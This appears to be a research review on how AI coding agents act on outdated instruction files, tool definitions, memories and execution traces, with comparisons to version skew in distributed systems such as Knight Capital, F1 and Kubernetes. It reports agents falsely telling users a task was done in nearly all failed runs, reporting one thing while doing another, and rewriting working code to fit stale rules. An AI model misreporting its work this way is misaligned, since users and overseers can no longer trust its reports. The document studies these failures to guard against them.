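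The agents were asked only to fix a bug, and users often want other files left alone. In 22 of its 120 runs on aghub, Haiku pointed out other outdated parts of the file in its final reply, and often explained that they were outside the task. So the lack of repairs is evidence about what these agents do by default, but it doesn't show that they would have failed to maintain the file if asked.

The two studies both used Sonnet 5.5 in Claude Code but found opposite behavior. The agent reported contradictory conventions but followed the file anyway, whereas it worked around outdated paths and usually didn't report them. One likely reason is that a missing folder stops the work, while following an outdated convention still produces code that runs.

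### Is this obedience or a false belief?

An agent that follows an instruction file may only be doing what it was told. "Use print" is a command, so it can't be false the way "the tests are in this folder" can. A team may write such a rule because the existing code does something else and needs to change.

For the conventions, this objection seems largely right. Claude Code described the existing code accurately, so it had no false belief about it. The precedence sentence supports the same reading. It contained no information about any particular project, so to follow it the agents had to find the conventions in the code themselves, and they clearly could. The sentence may also have prompted Codex to look more carefully, so ignorance of the existing convention remains possible in the 60 runs where Codex followed the file without comment. But in the 20 rewrites, Codex must have seen the old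 convention to replace it.

The figures of 86.4% and 93.9% therefore measure how often an agent followed the file when two sources disagreed, not how often it misjudged what the user wanted. The agents may have been wrong about that, but the projects gave them little evidence to judge by. Xu and Wu note that instruction files mix real rules with descriptions of the code phrased as commands. "Run the tests before you commit" is a rule, whereas "use print for progress messages" may only record what the code did when somebody wrote the line.

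Obedience is a much weaker explanation for agents' use of the outdated test command. The command was meant to run tests, and nobody would want an agent to check a repair without running any, so an agent that used it presumably wrongly expected it to find the tests. Obedience also cannot explain the 20 aghub runs in which agents used the old folder after the researchers had removed the line. Those agents seem to have guessed the location from the structure of the code, so some of the mistakes in the outdated condition might have occurred without the instruction.

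The rewrites also do the same damage, such as failing tests, whether Codex misunderstood the code or deliberately changed it to match an old rule. In both cases, the gap between reports and actions is a problem for measurement.

The false beliefs about paths resemble late errors, because the agent relied on an arrangement that had ended. But someone other than the agent had changed the project, and Claude Code had loaded the instruction file correctly. The file's stored and running versions matched, but both described the project incorrectly.

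### What applies to agents that write their own instructions

Neither study tested an agent that had written the outdated text itself, although agents do write instruction files. Claude Code can generate a project's first instruction file with its /init command, and Anthropic says a user can also ask it to add a rule. *Configuration Smells in AGENTS.md Files* (2026) lists leaving generated files unreviewed as a common mistake, since outdated instructions can become permanent.

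*Self-Improving AI Coding Agents Through Accumulated Behavioral Rules* (Aggarwal and Farhady Ghalaty, 2026) describes a more deliberate system at Microsoft. Its instruction file grew from 5 to 18 behavioural rules in about three weeks. Most came from reviewers, automated checks or faults in service, but four were self-discovered. Agents load the updated file in later sessions, and the team rarely removes a rule.

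In a system like this, a new session is in much the same position as the agents in the two experiments. It receives the rule as an instruction, without the conversation in which an earlier session wrote it, and the code may have changed since. The experimental results probably apply best to this case. An agent that wrote "use print" in March could well follow that rule in June, after moving most of the code to logging.

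There is some direct evidence that agents make their own instructions outdated. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi (2026), in *Lessons Outlive Their Failures*, replayed a task in which an agent adds a *skill*, a file of instructions that agents load for a particular kind of work. Other documents in the repository stated the number of skills. In all three runs without an automatic check, the agent added the skill but left one or two of these counts wrong. With the check, the two agents that attempted the task corrected every count. Three runs against two in one person's repository is very little data, and a wrong count is fairly harmless. But here the agent's own edit made the description of its scaffold false, which did not happen in either of the larger studies.

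A later session could judge an old rule better if it knew why the rule existed. *Why Does CLAUDE.md Keep Growing?* (Chakrabarti, 2026) tracked 247,694 instructions in 1,867 repositories and found that people deleted their own instructions 1.33 times as often as other people's. An agent starting a new session may be more like someone reading another person's instructions than someone reading their own. In the paper's experiments, agents that maintained a set of instructions over 51 rounds ended with 211.3% more than they needed. When they could record the reason for each instruction in a comment and read it later, the excess was 1.4%, with no loss of performance.

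These comments were visible to the agent maintaining the instructions but not to the agent following them. Claude Code similarly removes some comments when it loads CLAUDE.md, although an agent that opens the file with its reading tool can see them. A reason stored in such a comment would help an agent decide whether to delete a rule, but not whether the rule still applies in the middle of a task. A reason that matters during the work therefore needs to be in the visible text.

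The results are harder to apply to the session in which the agent makes the edit. That agent has a record of the change, so it has better reason than any of the tested agents to distrust the old text. But after an edit to the main CLAUDE.md file, the old text normally remains in the context as an instruction, while the new text appears only in the agent's own tool calls. If Xu and Wu are right about how models rank their sources, the agent could still follow the old rule, even while correctly reporting that it had changed it.

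## Experiments with outdated memories and observations

An agent may follow an outdated instruction file simply because it is an instruction. It has less reason to obey its own earlier calls, notes and test results, so experiments with these come closer to testing what an agent believes. In two studies, researchers changed a tool that the agent was calling. Xu and colleagues changed it between two tasks, while Kim and Kang (2026), in *When Valid Tool Calls Change Meaning*, changed it after the agent had chosen a call but before the call ran. The other experiments changed facts in files, program code or the agent's description of itself. The agent had not edited its own tools in any of these experiments.

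### When experience with a tool goes out of date

Xu and colleagues built a calendar, a task list and a mail client, each in two versions that differed in one detail. An agent first completed a task, such as scheduling a meeting, on one version. It then received a similar task in the same conversation, on either the same version or the other one. The researchers discarded failed attempts at the first task. For comparison, some agents did only the second task. The researchers tested six models, with 12,624 runs across all the experiments.

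The services gave the same reply to a call in the old form as to a correct one, and ignored any field they didn't recognise. The agent could find out that a service had changed by searching the documentation or by using a read tool to see what the service had stored. The current tool definition could also list the new form for some changes, such as the calendar's renamed field, but it didn't help with others. For example, a task's priority was a number from 1 to 4 in both versions, but the highest priority was 1 in one version and 4 in the other.

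| Where the agent could learn of the change | Success without experience | Success with out-of-date experience | First write in the old form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool definition and documentation | 100% | 49% | 69% |
| Documentation only (new field or value) | 100% | 26% | 99% |
| Documentation only (new meaning of a number) | 88% | 42% | 99% |
| Neither, only by checking the stored result | 63% | 23% | 100% |

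A write here is a call that changes data. Agents whose experience came from the current version of the tool succeeded in almost every run, so experience helped until the tool changed.

Listing the change in the tool definition reduced copying of the old form from 99% to 69%. This comparison is fair because the first two rows of the table cover the same three changes. Most agents still copied the old form when they had the correct definition, so Cursor's failure to refresh its tool list is only part of the problem.

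Agents with experience seem to have stopped checking the documentation. Without experience, agents searched it before the first write in every run where it was the only source for the field names. With experience, at most 6% searched it in any of these tests. In one run, GLM-5.3-Flash noticed that the definition no longer listed a field and used it anyway: "The tool accepted duration_minutes before. I'll do the same." This statement of a late error is about as clear as any in these experiments, where most of the evidence is behaviour. Agents also copied details that didn't matter, such as the exact format of a start time, so they may have made some of the old calls by imitation, without any belief about the version.

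When the documentation was complete, agents with out-of-date experience failed in 348 runs and told the user that the task was done in 347 of them.

Checking the stored result made a large difference. Across five changes, three of which were visible in the tool definition, 97 runs used the old form and then read back the result, and 94 of these succeeded. Another 184 runs used the old form without reading back the result, and 183 of these failed. Counting only mistakes at the first write would miss most of the difference between Qwen3.8-Flash, which used the old form in 88% of runs, and MiniMax-M3, which used it in 95%. Qwen read back the result every time and always succeeded, while MiniMax never did and succeeded in 5% of runs.

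Xu and colleagues also stored the experience outside the conversation and had the second task refer to people or other details from the first, so that it depended on the stored experience. Out-of-date experience lowered success from 99% to 72% when the agent had written itself a memory file, and from 91% to 61% when it had saved a reusable Python script with a note. The script is the closest of these to a self-made tool. The agent could be right about which script it was running and still be wrong about its effect, because the service the script called had changed. Success after a change also fell with more practice, from 46% with one earlier task in the conversation to 33% with three and 26% with ten.

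The services in these experiments were small and artificial, and they changed in only one way at a time. *MCPEvol-Bench* (2026), which classifies changes across versions of 515 real MCP servers, describes updates that alter a tool's interface and its rules together. Some of those updates would produce an error message, which an agent could notice more easily than a silent change.

### Notices and version labels did little

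Xu and colleagues then tried to prevent the failures. The table shows how often agents with outdated experience in their conversation succeeded after each addition.

| Addition | Complete documentation | Incomplete documentation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46% | 23% |
| Version number in the tool descriptions, with a notice of an update | 50% | Not tested |
| Instruction in the system prompt to read the documentation | 29% | Not tested |
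| The same instruction next to the user's request | 99% | 25% |
| Instruction to check the stored result and correct it | 91% | 69% |
| Stored result returned after every write | 79% | Not tested |

Labelling memories also helped only a little. When a memory file was labelled with the service version in use when the agent wrote it, success rose from 72% to 77%. The label led more agents to search the documentation, but only 44% did, up from 24%. This weakens the case for labelling an agent's notes with the running version, at least as the only precaution.

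The update notice gave a date and pointed to the documentation but didn't describe the change. When the researchers put the documentation next to the request, the success rate was 99%. MOSS's announcement after a swap might therefore work better if it described how the new version differs, although nobody has tested this.

Checking the result was the only addition that worked well even with incomplete documentation, but it took 6.5 model calls per task with complete documentation and 10.6 without, compared with about three for an agent whose experience was current. Returning the stored result automatically took only 4.6 calls, but agents sometimes ignored the result. In 59 of the 77 remaining failures, the agent saw that the stored result was wrong and made no further write.

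When the researchers wrote the conversation for the earlier task themselves and included a step that checked the result, agents copied that step too, and their success rate after a change was 88% instead of 46%. An experiment with invented histories could therefore seriously underestimate how often agents fail after a change.

### A tool that changes after the agent has chosen a call

An agent's knowledge of a tool can become outdated between the time it chooses a call and the time the call runs. Kim and Kang point out that the call may have to wait for a person to approve it or for the scaffold to reconnect to the server, and a different version may be running by then.

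One example is GitHub's tool server. If a call to create a repository omits the privacy setting, version 1.4.0 makes the repository private and version 1.3.0 makes it public. An agent that has read the description for 1.4.0 can reasonably leave the setting out. If someone rolls the server back before the call runs, the repository will be public. This is an early error, meaning the agent acted on a newer version than the one that handled the call. Explicitly setting the repository to private avoided the problem.

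Kim and Kang also tested this in Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol and an artificial tool. They changed the tool's default while calls were waiting for permission, and all 12 waiting calls had the new effect. The agent's belief matched the running version when it made its decision, so these cases are poor evidence about how well agents keep track of changes. But they show that an agent could check the version correctly and still be wrong about it by the time the call runs.

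An agent also cannot always detect such a change from the tool's description. In two releases of a reference server for Git, the relevant tool description was identical, but the older release created a file in response to a call that the newer one rejected.

### Facts that change after the agent has read them

*When Agent Context Goes Stale* deals with facts about the world, which in its experiments are sentences in text files. It gives a formal definition of a stale observation. Suppose an agent reads a resource R, such as a file, and the result o goes into its context. Then

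o is stale at step j if o is in the context at step j and o ≠ read(R, j),

where read(R, j) is what the agent would get by reading R again at that step. The definition applies to the context, not to the agent's belief. An agent that has read the file again may have both values in its context and rely on the right one. The old observation is still stale, but the agent has made no mistake.

Concord, the system that the paper introduces, corrects the context before the model uses it again. Its version for files works like this:

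1. When the agent reads a file, Concord records which part of the file the text came from and computes a hash, or fingerprint, of the whole file.
2. When the agent program's editing tool writes to the file, Concord compares the new hash with the old one. If they differ, it finds the observations that the edit may have affected.
3. If the change to an observation is small, Concord *refreshes* it, replacing the old text in the context with the new.
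4. If the change is larger, Concord *withdraws* the old text and requires the agent to read the file again.

A change counts as small if the old and new text have the same number of tokens (the short pieces of text that a model processes) and at most a fifth of the tokens differ, or at most two in a very short passage. It also counts as small if the two texts have a similarity score of at least 0.78. Refreshing saves the agent a step, while withdrawing avoids patching a passage that may no longer make sense.

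The test used 40 questions from HotpotQA, a dataset whose questions require facts from several documents. The researchers put a false fact in the documents, waited for the agent to read it, then restored the original, so the agent had the false fact in its context and the true one on disk. The table shows how many of the 40 questions each model answered correctly.

| Help given to the agent | Claude Sonnet 5 | GLM 5.2 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
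|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 15 | 24 |
| Alert that a file had changed | 26 | 23 | 31 |
| Tool showing the change, which the agent had to use | 36 | 31 | 38 |
| Concord | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| No false fact, for comparison | 40 | 40 | 40 |

The alerts failed mainly when agents didn't act on them. GLM 5.2 was correct in 17 of the 18 tasks in which it reread a file after the alert, but in only 6 of the other 22. Requiring agents to look at the change worked better but took more steps. Concord used 46% fewer tokens than that method across the three models.

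The perfect score mostly shows that Concord could find and replace the right text. If Concord replaces the false fact before the agent answers, the agent is in nearly the same position as one that never saw it. The agents could only search files, read them and answer. They had no shell, which would have let them inspect the files in other ways and might have helped them recover more often without Concord. A shell would also have made changes harder for Concord to detect, because the prototype detects only those made through one editing tool.

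Concord doesn't correct conclusions the agent has already drawn. If the agent reads that free shipping starts at 100 and writes a plan based on that number, Concord can update the number from the file but leaves the plan unchanged.

### Old test results that bring back a fixed bug

An agent that repairs code often works from an execution trace, a record of how the program behaved in its tests. *Looping Is Not Reliability* (Gao, Yang and Yang, 2026) studies what happens when the trace describes an earlier version of the program. Only the code under repair changes in this study, and the agent's own tools stay the same.

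For each of 27 short Python tasks, the researchers saved one wrong program and one correct one. They gave a model the correct program with a trace and asked for a revision, but allowed it to return the code unchanged. Each condition had 135 trials, five per task. The 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 broke the code in 4 trials when the trace came from the correct program, and in 34 when it came from the wrong program but was presented as current. The 7-billion-parameter version broke the code in 5 trials with the correct program's trace and 12 with the wrong program's.

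One task involved a Caesar cipher, which shifts each letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. The correct program used a shift of 4 and the wrong one a shift of 12. When given the old trace, the smaller model changed 4 back to 12 in all five trials. The trace contained accurate information about the tests, but it was about a different program.

Some of the damage probably came from giving the model any long report and asking for a revision, rather than from the outdated trace itself, because neutral text of the same length led the larger model to break the code in 17 trials. After correction for multiple comparisons, the difference between outdated and current traces was statistically significant only for the larger model, and the difference between the outdated trace and the neutral text was not significant. Both models are small by current standards, and larger ones may behave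 differently.

Gao and colleagues propose attaching a hash of the code to every trace and not using the trace for a revision if the current code has a different hash. In a replay of the recorded trials, this rule blocked all 34 failures, which was guaranteed because every outdated trace came from different code.

Neither this method nor Concord would be safe for an agent's own tools without a change, because both were built for cases where the stored version is the one that matters. Suppose an agent edits its tool server but the old process keeps running. Concord would correctly replace the old source code in the agent's context with the new code, which would give the agent more reason to think the new code was live. A new trace from the server would still describe the old program, so a scaffold that labelled it with the hash of the edited file would be wrong. The hash would have to come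 from the code the process had loaded.

### Memories that survive a rollback

Tallam's experiment involves an edit to the agent's self-description, which is part of its scaffold, but again the agent didn't make the edit. Much of the new behaviour outlasted the restoration because the agent's memories are separate from the description file. While the edited description was in use, the agent saved some of its exchanges with users who rewarded speed and confidence. After the restoration, the scaffold gave the model these memories along with the original description.

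As a result, the agent no longer matched its own description. A judge model scored the match at 7.0 before the restoration and 3.6 after it. Anyone who read the restored file, including the agent, would have expected more careful answers than the agent gave. Tallam calls this a ratchet because more memories come to depend on an edit the longer it stays in use, so a later restoration achieves less.

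Another possible reading is that the agent was responding sensibly to its users. The memories recorded that users liked fast answers, and restoring the description didn't make that false. A memory about a tool, like the one about the search limit in the MOSS example, is easier to judge because restoring the old tool makes the memory false.

A second test by Tallam, with GPT-4o mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, is weaker evidence than it first appears. Tallam measured how far each answer had moved from the original agent's answer and calculated

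remaining share = difference after restoration / difference with the edit and memories.

The average on a measure of meaning was 0.78 for GPT-4o mini and 0.80 for Claude Haiku 4.5. But the memories were 50 general technical questions and answers that Tallam had prepared in advance, so the agent hadn't formed them under the edited description. Any extra text in the context might have changed the answers as much. Tallam acknowledges that the test can't rule this out and has planned a larger one that includes unrelated text of the same length.

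Whether outdated memories do harm depends on how readily agents follow them. In *The Compliance Trap*, Chen, Bai and Yuille (2026) gave web-browsing agents notes that were plausible but wrong for the task. Five models followed the notes at the first step in 63% to 72% of cases. In those cases, the notes lowered success by 2 percentage points for the least affected model and 26 for the most affected, and models that did better without notes generally lost more. The researchers wrote the notes, which had never been correct, and chose tasks where notes were known to affect the outcome, so the figures don't estimate how often agents follow their own outdated memories.

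The obvious remedy is to roll back the memories too. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) recommends that a recovery plan cover tool versions and settings, and restore a memory snapshot if the update changed the agent's memory. *ChronoMem* (2026) describes a system that can return an agent's whole memory to an earlier state. Restoring the whole memory would remove a false note about a search tool, but also anything useful the agent had learned since the snapshot, such as a user's new address.

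A more selective rollback requires a record of which memories came from which version, and which decisions relied on them. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with persistent memory, found that rollback was the rarest capability in the systems it covered. Most could not identify the decisions that a bad memory had influenced, so deleting the memory would not undo its effects.

The agent could instead correct its notes after each change, but current agents are not very good at this. *Repo2Skill-Evo* (2026) gave six agents a set of skills for working with a software project, along with the complete list of code changes in the project's next release. Their job was to revise the outdated lines and leave the rest alone. If G is the set of outdated lines and R is the set of lines that the agent changed or deleted, the score is

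F₁ = 2 × (number of lines in both G and R) / (lines in G + lines in R).

An agent loses points both for missing outdated lines and for changing correct ones. Across 105 releases of 57 projects, the agents' average scores ranged from 29.9% to 69.7%. Some missed whole files that needed changes, while others found more outdated lines but also rewrote lines that were still correct.

The skills described outside projects, and other models had drafted them before an expert revised them. An agent updating notes about its own search tool would usually have much less to do. It would also know what it had just changed, whereas the agents in the experiment had to work this out from the release. But it would still have to find every note that depended on the old behaviour, including notes that never mention the search tool by name.

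## Version skew in distributed systems

On 1 August 2012, the US stockbroker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million after a software update reached only seven of its eight order-routing servers, leaving the eighth running the old code. This was an extreme case of *version skew*, in which interacting parts of a system use different versions of software, data formats or settings. Version skew is a routine problem in *distributed systems*, where programs on several machines work together by exchanging messages or sharing stored data. The Knight failure is only indirect evidence about stale self-models, because no AI agent was editing its own tools. But Knight's staff were wrong about which version was running, and investigators documented the case unusually well.

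### The server that missed the update

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) published its findings in a settlement order. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), Knight's router, SMARS, received each customer's order (the "parent") and sent smaller "child" orders to trading venues until it had filled the parent. Knight changed SMARS so that customers could use a New York Stock Exchange programme for retail orders, which was due to open on 1 August. The conditions for the failure had built up over nine years:

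1. In 2003, Knight stopped using a SMARS function called Power Peg but left its code on the servers.
2. In 2005, Knight moved the counter that told Power Peg when a parent order was full. Nobody retested Power Peg, which from then on would have kept sending child orders without limit.
3. The new code of 2012 reused a flag, a yes/no setting on an order, that had once activated Power Peg. Knight meant to delete Power Peg at the same time, so that the flag would activate only the new function.
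4. From 27 July, Knight installed the new code on a few servers at a time. A technician missed the eighth server. No second person checked the work, and no written procedure required a check.

When the market opened at 9:30, the seven updated servers handled the flagged orders correctly. On the eighth, the same flag activated Power Peg. Another part of Knight's system recorded that the parent orders had been filled, but this information never reached SMARS. In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to 4 million trades in 154 stocks.

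From about 8:01, pre-market orders caused an internal system at Knight to send staff emails that mentioned SMARS and an error described as "Power Peg disabled". Staff received 97 of them before the market opened at 9:30. Like the result of a probe, the emails gave evidence that the update was incomplete, because a full update should have left no Power Peg code to cause such an error. But Knight hadn't designed them as alerts, staff generally didn't review them, and nobody used them to diagnose the fault after the market opened. The wording may not have helped, since "disabled" suggests that Power Peg was safely off.

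Until then, Knight's staff had believed the update was complete, but one of the eight servers was not correctly updated. A spot check that missed that server would have found only correct ones and supported their belief.

### Why removing the new code spread the fault

Knight's technology team tried to find the fault while SMARS was still sending orders. In one attempt, the team uninstalled the new code from the seven servers that had it. Flagged orders then activated Power Peg on those servers too.

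| Servers | Before the attempted remedy | After the attempted remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The seven with the update | New code, correct orders | Old code, runaway orders |
| The eighth | Old code, runaway orders | Old code, runaway orders |

The SEC did not report what the team believed, but removing the new code makes sense only if the team thought that code was sending the bad orders. That was a reasonable first guess on the day a new function went live, and returning to the previous version is often the right response to a bad release. Here, the previous version was at fault. If the team had known that the eighth server was still running it, the obvious remedy would have been to disconnect that server.

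The old code had been safe only as long as orders didn't carry the flag, but the team probably also assumed it was still safe because it had run without trouble the week before. Uninstalling the new code didn't remove the flag from incoming orders, so the rollback left seven more servers running the old code on flagged orders. An agent makes the same kind of mistake when it removes a correct repair because its tool server is still running the old code.

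The SEC concluded that a simple second check of the installation could have prevented the disaster. Knight had an earlier warning about outdated data in October 2011, when a trading desk kept using test data after a weekend exercise and lost nearly $7.5 million once trading began on Monday. Knight added the test data to a checklist but, according to the SEC, still had no way to test whether its systems were relying on stale data. The firm agreed to pay $12 million to settle the charges without admitting or denying the findings (SEC, 2013).

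### What goes wrong when two versions meet

Knight's failure combined several unlucky decisions, but old and new versions of software are often incompatible in more ordinary ways. *Understanding and Detecting Software Upgrade Failures in Distributed Systems* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2021) examined 123 upgrade failures in eight widely used systems, including the databases Cassandra and HBase, the file system HDFS, and Kafka, which passes streams of messages between programs. Cassandra and HDFS together accounted for 82 of the failures.

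Incompatible interactions between two versions caused 63% of the cases. Another 33% came from the upgrade procedure interfering with the system's normal work, and the rest from incompatible settings or software libraries. Of the problems between versions, 60% involved stored data and 40% involved network messages. Stopping the whole system before an upgrade prevents the network problems but not the storage problems, because the new version still has to read what the old one wrote. An agent that replaces its container all at once can have the same storage problem when it reads its old memories.

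The researchers found these cases by searching bug trackers for the word "upgrade" and excluded faults that would also occur in a fresh installation of the new version. The 63% is a share of upgrade failures and doesn't show how often upgrades fail. In an earlier random sample of 198 failures, only seven were upgrade failures. Upgrade failures tend to be serious, though. Of the 123 failures, 67% affected all or most users, compared with 24% in an earlier study of failures in general.

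Several of the failures closely resemble the errors that agents can make about their tools:

- **The same words with a new meaning.** A Kafka client on version 0.11 sent a request with one field set to "default". The server, on version 2.1.0, read the message correctly but took "default" to mean something else, and the request failed. The privacy setting in GitHub's tool server, which Kim and Kang studied, changed meaning in a similar way.
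- **An outdated belief about another machine.** During an upgrade of Cassandra, a machine on the old version could receive a message from an upgraded machine before it had learned the sender's new version. It treated the sender as still old and asked it for data that the two should not have exchanged. The developers fixed this by putting the version number in the message itself.
- **A workaround that outlasted the problem.** HDFS client software waited 30 seconds for a storage machine to restart, which was enough for an ordinary restart but not for an upgrade. It then marked the machine as bad and went on avoiding it after the upgrade had finished.
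- **A version number that promised too much.** Developers raised the number on one release's storage format from 19 to 31. Later versions expected any format above 24 to use compression, which this release didn't support, so they failed to read its files.

The second and third cases are effectively late errors, because a program relied on another machine's old state after that state had changed. The last case shows the risk of relying on version labels alone. The number correctly identified the version, but other programs used it to determine what the software could do and got the wrong result.

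### Finding the failures before users do

Standard tests run one version at a time, which helps explain why 63% of the failures with known release dates came to light only after release. Zhang and colleagues found that testing upgrades needn't take many resources. No failure required more than three machines, close to 90% needed no special timing, and over 80% could occur between two consecutive versions.

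They built two tools based on these findings. DUPTester simulates a three-machine cluster on one computer and runs a system's existing tests around an upgrade. It covers upgrades that stop the whole system, upgrades that replace one machine at a time, and new machines joining an old cluster. It found 20 previously unknown failures in four systems, and 14 of these crashed the upgraded machine. But it reproduced only five of 15 known failures.

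DUPChecker compares the data format definitions in two versions of a system without running either. In HBase, for example, it detected that a new version required a field that the previous version never wrote. Across seven systems it found 878 incompatibilities, which it classed as 700 errors and 178 warnings. It can only find problems in formats that developers have defined in a standard way, and most of the format problems in the original 123 failures involved custom formats.

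*UpFuzz* (Han, P C and colleagues, 2026) extended this work by generating new tests instead of reusing old ones. An upgrade can take from tens of seconds to minutes, so a tool can't try one after every random test. UpFuzz therefore reserves upgrades for tests that make the old version store unusual data in a format that the new version has changed. It found 15 previously unknown format failures in the latest stable versions of Cassandra, HBase and HDFS. Six crashed the cluster and four lost or corrupted data.

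Some upgrade faults appear only under specific conditions. Han and colleagues give the example of a known Cassandra fault. After an upgrade from version 2.2 to 3.0, a request for one row of a table returned two, but only if the row ended exactly at the edge of a storage block and somebody had deleted the table's last column. Every other request worked, so an operator who tried a few would have concluded that the upgrade was sound.

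Such failures still occur. Han and colleagues attribute the Google Cloud outage of 12 June 2025, which affected 1.4 million users, to a format mismatch between the old and new versions of a control service. In etcd, the database where Kubernetes keeps its records, a new machine could copy an incorrect membership list from an older one. According to etcd's *Follow Up*, the error was harmless in version 3.5, which relied on a different copy of the list, but could make an upgrade to 3.6 fail because 3.6 relied on the incorrect copy. A false note in an agent's memory could similarly have no effect for months, until a new version of the agent began to use it.

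Ostrow (2026), an engineer at OpenAI, argues in the talk *Escaping Version Skew* that standard data formats can't express all the rules programs rely on, and that tracking breaking changes by hand is too much work for any engineer. The Kafka failure supports the first point, because the message was in a valid format and both programs could read it.

### Erlang: current code and old code

Some systems accept that versions will coexist and limit how they can do so. Erlang, a programming language that Ericsson created for telephone exchanges, allows a running system to hold two versions of each module. Erlang/OTP's *Erlang Reference Manual* calls them "current" and "old". Both can run at once, in different processes. (An Erlang process is a small task inside the running system, and one system can have thousands.)

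Suppose a process runs a function called loop in a module called m. The function waits for a message, deals with it and then calls itself to wait for the next one. An update goes as follows:

1. The process is running version A, the only version.
2. Someone loads version B, which becomes the current code. A becomes the old code, and the process carries on in A.
3. An ordinary message arrives. The process deals with it and calls loop(). A call without the module's name stays in the same version, so the process is still in A.
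4. A message called code_switch arrives. In response, the process calls m:loop(). A call with the module's name always goes to the current code, so the process moves to B.

The programmer therefore decides where an Erlang process can switch to new code. In this example it switches between messages, when it isn't halfway through a piece of work. When Gödel Agent's main function calls itself, it always runs the new code, but in Erlang this depends on how the programmer writes the call.

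If an operator sends code_switch before loading B, the process calls m:loop() and re-enters A, which is still the current code. The process stays in A when the operator loads B a moment later. An operator who remembered sending the message and knew that B had loaded successfully could easily make an early error, believing that the process was already running B.

Erlang limits how long a process can keep running old code. If someone loads a third version, C, the system removes the first, A, and terminates any process still running it. The second version, B, becomes the old code and C the current code. Terminating a process is drastic, but it ensures that no process is ever more than one version behind.

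A module can also specify a function to run when it loads. If that function fails, Erlang discards the new code and keeps using the current code. Before release 19, the same failure could turn the working code into old code without replacing it, leaving no version that new calls could reach.

### F1: adding an index without stopping the database

F1 is the database that Google built for its advertising business. *Online, Asynchronous Schema Change in F1*, by Rae, Rollins and colleagues, describes hundreds of F1 servers that share the same stored data. Each server keeps its own copy of the *schema*, the definition of the tables and their columns. The servers can't all change to a new schema at the same moment, and F1 has no reliable list of which servers are running.

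This can corrupt the data. Suppose an administrator adds an *index* of phone numbers to a table of customers, so that servers can look up a number without reading the whole table. A server that has loaded the new schema adds a customer, Ana, and an index entry for her number. A second server, which still has the old schema, then deletes Ana's row but not the index entry, because its schema has no index. The index entry now refers to a row that no longer exists, and it remains even after every server has loaded the new schema.

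Each server did exactly what its own schema required. The problem is that the change was too abrupt, so F1 introduces the index through two intermediate states. In the *delete-only* state, a server removes index entries when necessary but never creates or reads them. In the *write-only* state, it creates and removes entries but doesn't use them to answer queries. The complete change has four steps:

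1. **From absent to delete-only.** Some servers have no index in their schema and the others can only delete from it. No server creates entries, so none can be left behind.
2. **From delete-only to write-only.** A write-only server adds Ana and an index entry. If a delete-only server then deletes Ana, it removes the entry as well. A delete-only server may also add a customer, Ben, without an entry, but this does no harm yet because no server reads the index.
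3. **Filling the gaps.** Once every server is write-only, a background job adds the missing entries, both for Ben and for customers who were in the table before the change began.
4. **From write-only to public.** Some servers now use the index to answer queries, while the others only maintain it. Since the index is complete and every server keeps it up to date, both give correct results.

Skipping the delete-only state would bring back the original problem, with one server creating entries that another can't delete. Skipping the write-only state would let a delete-only server add Ben without an entry while a server in the public state searched the index and reported that Ben didn't exist. The background job also has to wait until every server is write-only. Otherwise a delete-only server could add another customer without an entry after the job had finished with that part of the table.

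Rae and colleagues prove that these steps keep the data consistent if no server is ever more than one schema behind. F1 ensures this with a *lease*, a period of several minutes for which a server may use its copy of the schema. To renew the lease, the server reads the official copy again. If it can't renew, it shuts down, and the surrounding system restarts it on a healthy machine. Suppose F1 publishes schema S at time t₀, and publishes no other before time t₁. Then

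if t₁ > t₀ + lease period, every server at t₁ either uses S or can't save changes.

F1 therefore waits at least one lease period between publishing schemas, so it never has to check which version a server is running. A write that began under one schema and finished two schemas later could still cause problems, so each write has a deadline after which the storage system rejects it.

Under this protocol, even a schema change that doesn't require filling in data takes 10 to 20 minutes. In logs covering about ten weeks and 19 schema changes, the median write took 107 milliseconds normally and 179 milliseconds during a change, though queries barely slowed down. While working on the formal proof, Rae and colleagues found two subtle faults in the live system. CockroachDB adopted the same states and two-version limit, according to a design note (CockroachDB, 2015).

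### Kubernetes: how far apart versions may be

Kubernetes permits a wider gap, but only in one direction. Its API server is the central program through which the other parts read and change the state of the system. On each machine, a program called the kubelet starts and monitors the containers. Under Kubernetes' *Version Skew Policy* for version 1.36, a kubelet may be up to three minor versions older than the API server but never newer. (The minor version is the number after the first point, such as the 36 in 1.36.)

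A large installation may have several API servers, which must be within one minor version of each other. If aₙ is the newest API server's minor version, aₒ the oldest's and k the kubelet's, the rules are

aₙ − aₒ ≤ 1 and aₙ − 3 ≤ k ≤ aₒ.

When all API servers run version 1.36, kubelets can run versions 1.33 to 1.36. If one API server is still at 1.35, kubelets can no longer run 1.36, because they might connect to a server older than themselves. Mixed versions within one component can therefore narrow the range of versions allowed in others.

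The rules also require operators to upgrade the API servers first and the kubelets last. Operators can leave kubelets on an older version, but once a kubelet is three versions behind, they have to upgrade it before they can upgrade the API servers again. The limit used to be two versions. Kubernetes' *KEP-3935* proposed raising it to three so that the oldest supported kubelet would work with the newest supported API server, which makes it easier to upgrade machines only once a year.

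These limits define which combinations the developers support. An operator who follows them still has to find out which versions are running.

### A record of what the controller has processed

Kubernetes deals with another kind of delay by numbering requests. For each object it manages, it stores a *specification* of what the user wants and a *status* that describes the current state. Programs called controllers try to make the two match. After a user edits the specification, the status may still describe the state before the edit, and a reader can't tell this from its text alone.

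Kubernetes keeps a number called `generation`, which goes up when the specification changes. When a controller writes a status, it can include `observedGeneration`, the generation it based that status on. In an example from Kubernetes' *Condition*, `generation` is 12 and `observedGeneration` is 9, so the status is out of date even if it reports that everything is ready.

Kubernetes only recently added support for this to pods, the small groups of containers it runs as a unit. *KEP-5067* proposed the feature to show which updates a pod's status reflected. Before that, users who requested more memory for a running pod had trouble telling when the change had taken effect. The feature became stable in version 1.35, released in December 2025 (Kubernetes, 2025). For a pod, the number shows the latest specification that the kubelet has seen and processed.

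This is good evidence, because the program that has to act on the change reports which change it has processed. A scaffold could keep similar numbers for an agent's tools. But matching numbers don't prove that the program inside the container works as intended. They also cover only changes to the specification, so both numbers stay the same if someone edits a file inside a running container.

### Where the comparison with agents holds

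An agent and its tools form a small distributed system. The code, tool descriptions and memories change at different times, as F1's servers do. Each can be correct by its own rules while the combination gives a wrong result.

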